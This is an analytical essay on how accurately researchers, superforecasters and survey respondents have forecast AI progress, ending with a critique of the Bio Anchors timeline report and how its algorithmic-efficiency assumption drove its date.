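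The misses on mathematics were the largest. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize Problem in about 2054. AI did so less than two years later. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that even in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters put the chance for 2026 at only 5%. Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work in other fields keep producing forecasts that are too slow.

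Forecasters have started to adjust, and superforecasters are no longer the group that expects the slowest progress. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected METR's time horizon at 80% success to reach eight hours by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030. Both groups still seem to have been too cautious about the near future. Their medians for the longest time horizon by the end of 2026 were 3.5 and 3.4 hours, and METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

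Superforecasters may also have underestimated how quickly AI would improve at forecasting. In a survey discussed in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability, by 2028. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably matched them but wasn't clearly ahead.

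### Why the results differ

Arranging the exercises by date shows that a forecast's accuracy depended a lot on when people made it:

| Forecasts made | Forecasters | Time ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI researchers | 5.5 years | About right overall, too slow on text and code |
| 2019 to 2023 | Metaculus tournament | Mostly up to about 2 years | Too slow on benchmarks, too fast on computing power and papers |
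| Summer 2022 | AI researchers | Under a year | Much too slow on text |
| June to October 2022 | Superforecasters and experts | Up to 3 years | Too slow on AI, too fast on green technology |
| Around the start of 2025 | AI Digest's readers | 1 year | Close on most benchmarks, too slow on revenue |
| 2025 and 2026 | LEAP | Up to about 18 months | Too slow on benchmarks and revenue |

Forecasts did worst when progress sped up soon after they were made, as it did with ChatGPT in late 2022 and in mathematics in 2026. Todd says that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was reasonable given the uncertainty, and it would have looked wise if progress had slowed, but the faster trend continued.

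Longer horizons don't explain the pattern. The 2016 researchers did tolerably when forecasting five and a half years ahead, while the 2022 researchers failed when forecasting three months ahead. Prieto found no difference in accuracy between questions that resolved within a year and those that took about two years.

Who the forecasters were matters more. AI Digest's respondents expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025. More than six months later, Todd expected only 32% by the end of 2026, and most of the LEAP panel expected even less. Both groups were forecasting the same test, so the questions can't explain the difference. AI Digest's respondents volunteered through a newsletter about fast AI progress, so their good results show that people with that outlook were right about 2025, not that AI experts in general can forecast benchmarks a year ahead.

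Forecasting errors also vary by type of question. Forecasters have mostly underestimated benchmark scores since 2019 and revenue since 2025, but they have tended to overestimate how much other people would notice. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds a similar split in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Its technical forecasts mostly held up, including chatbots that developed into agents and the size of the largest training run in 2024, while its political and cultural ones mostly didn't. Extending a trend works for computing power or test scores, but forecasters have no comparable trend to extend for what a government will do.

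### How many independent tests there have been

In the 2022 tournament, the experts gave each of the four AI results a higher probability than the superforecasters did. The four questions were not independent, because the same few language models raised the scores on the reading, knowledge and mathematics tests. If they had been independent, one could multiply the ratios of the experts' probabilities to the superforecasters', which gives odds of 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. The evidence is closer to 2.8 to 1, the average for a single question, if the four results are really one result measured four times.

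Levermore's 32 tasks have the same problem. By Alexander's dates, ChatGPT accounts for four of the ten that Levermore counted as done. If OpenAI had released it four months later, he would have counted six tasks as done, against an expected nine, and might well have concluded that the researchers had been too optimistic. But their Brier score would have improved from 0.21 to 0.14, because his rounding put their forecasts for three of the four tasks at only 10%.

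The record therefore contains far fewer independent tests than questions. A sceptic could say it amounts to a quiet period before late 2022 and one surprisingly fast period since. That is enough to show that most forecasters underestimated progress in the second period, but not that they will underestimate it in the next. Anyone who now moves every forecast earlier to correct for past errors is assuming that the acceleration will continue.

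### Does short-range accuracy carry over to the long range?

Levermore hoped the short-range scores would show whether to trust the same researchers about human-level AI. His data give a small reason for caution, because the researchers did reasonably well on forecasts five and a half years out, but their median date for AI proving top theorems was 2066.

The 2022 tournament was designed partly to test this link. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each person's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried about AI than the others, so relying only on them wouldn't change the long-range forecast much. This doesn't show that short-range skill is useless at long range, because nobody knows yet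 which estimates for 2100 are right.

AI Digest's survey also found that people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 predicted the 2025 benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Epoch AI offers one reason, using Lifland and Erdil as an example. Their AGI forecasts differ by decades, largely because they disagree about how closely benchmarks track progress towards AGI.

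niplav, in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, looked at the question with about 45,000 forecasts each from Metaculus and PredictionBook, another forecasting site. Within a single question, forecasts improved as the answer got closer. Across all forecasts, the correlation between the Brier score and the time until the answer was almost nil, at 0.02 on one site and −0.02 on the other. It would be a mistake to conclude that ten years ahead is as easy to forecast as ten days. People ask different questions about the distant future, often about things that change slowly, and these may simply be easier. The data also stop at ten years, and niplav knew of no large collection of resolved forecasts that looked further ahead.

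In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute still plans to find out which forecasters were most accurate on short-range questions, such as those about programming benchmarks, and then look at what they believe about other topics. That is worth doing, but Sempere (2023) had already warned in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that excellent forecasters, who built their records on questions that resolved soon, are an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

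### Bio Anchors: good inputs, doubtful date

A long-range forecast can also go wrong even when most of its reasoning is sound. In 2020 Cotra published the Bio Anchors report, probably the most influential AI timeline forecast of its day. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI from several biological comparisons, such as the computation done by a human brain. She then estimated how fast the computation available to AI developers was growing and calculated when it would be enough. Her median date was in the early 2050s.

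Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that most of Cotra's Bio Anchors report has aged well. Progress has come largely from more computation, as Cotra assumed, and she was close on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper. But she assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. Because of this and some smaller errors in the same direction, she expected the "effective" computation available for training to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, when it actually grew by a factor of 10.7.

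A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose AI developers in 2020 needed 10¹² times more effective computation than they had, roughly the scale that Astral Codex Ten describes. The number of years this takes is the logarithm of 10¹² divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth:

| Growth in effective computation | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 times a year, as expected | 21.6 | 2042 |
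| 8.3 times a year, correcting only the algorithms | 13.1 | 2033 |
| 10.7 times a year, correcting everything | 11.7 | 2032 |

The full models give similar dates. Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Bio Anchors, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development, had a median of 2043. In 2025, John Crox replaced Davidson's growth figures with measured ones and got 2030.

The biological comparisons attracted most of the criticism, but they affected the result much less than the growth rate did. Keeping only the most plausible comparison barely changes the result. Cotra had said that algorithms were the part she had studied least. She relied mainly on one paper about image recognition, which implied efficiency gains of about 68% a year, and lowered the figure because she thought progress on a broader goal would be slower. Later research found much faster gains on the hardest tasks, where there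 is more left to improve.

By most definitions AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody can yet score forecasts against its actual date. Under the censored log score, though, Bio Anchors is currently ahead of anyone who said in 2020 that AGI would probably arrive by 2025. Astral Codex Ten calls the 2050s implausible because current forecasts range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, but those forecasts could be wrong too. The corrected model agrees with current opinion, but that is weaker support than it looks because both rest on the same recent growth in computation.

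Bio Anchors' clearer fault is overconfidence. It gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as today's median forecast, although its author knew that one of its main inputs was a rough guess. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in an early review that the model used single values for inputs such as algorithmic progress where it should have used ranges. In the simplified calculation, giving equal odds to algorithmic progress of 30% and 200% a year would have split the forecast between 2042 and 2033. This would have shown a reader in 2020 that the answer depended mostly on a number nobody had studied carefully.
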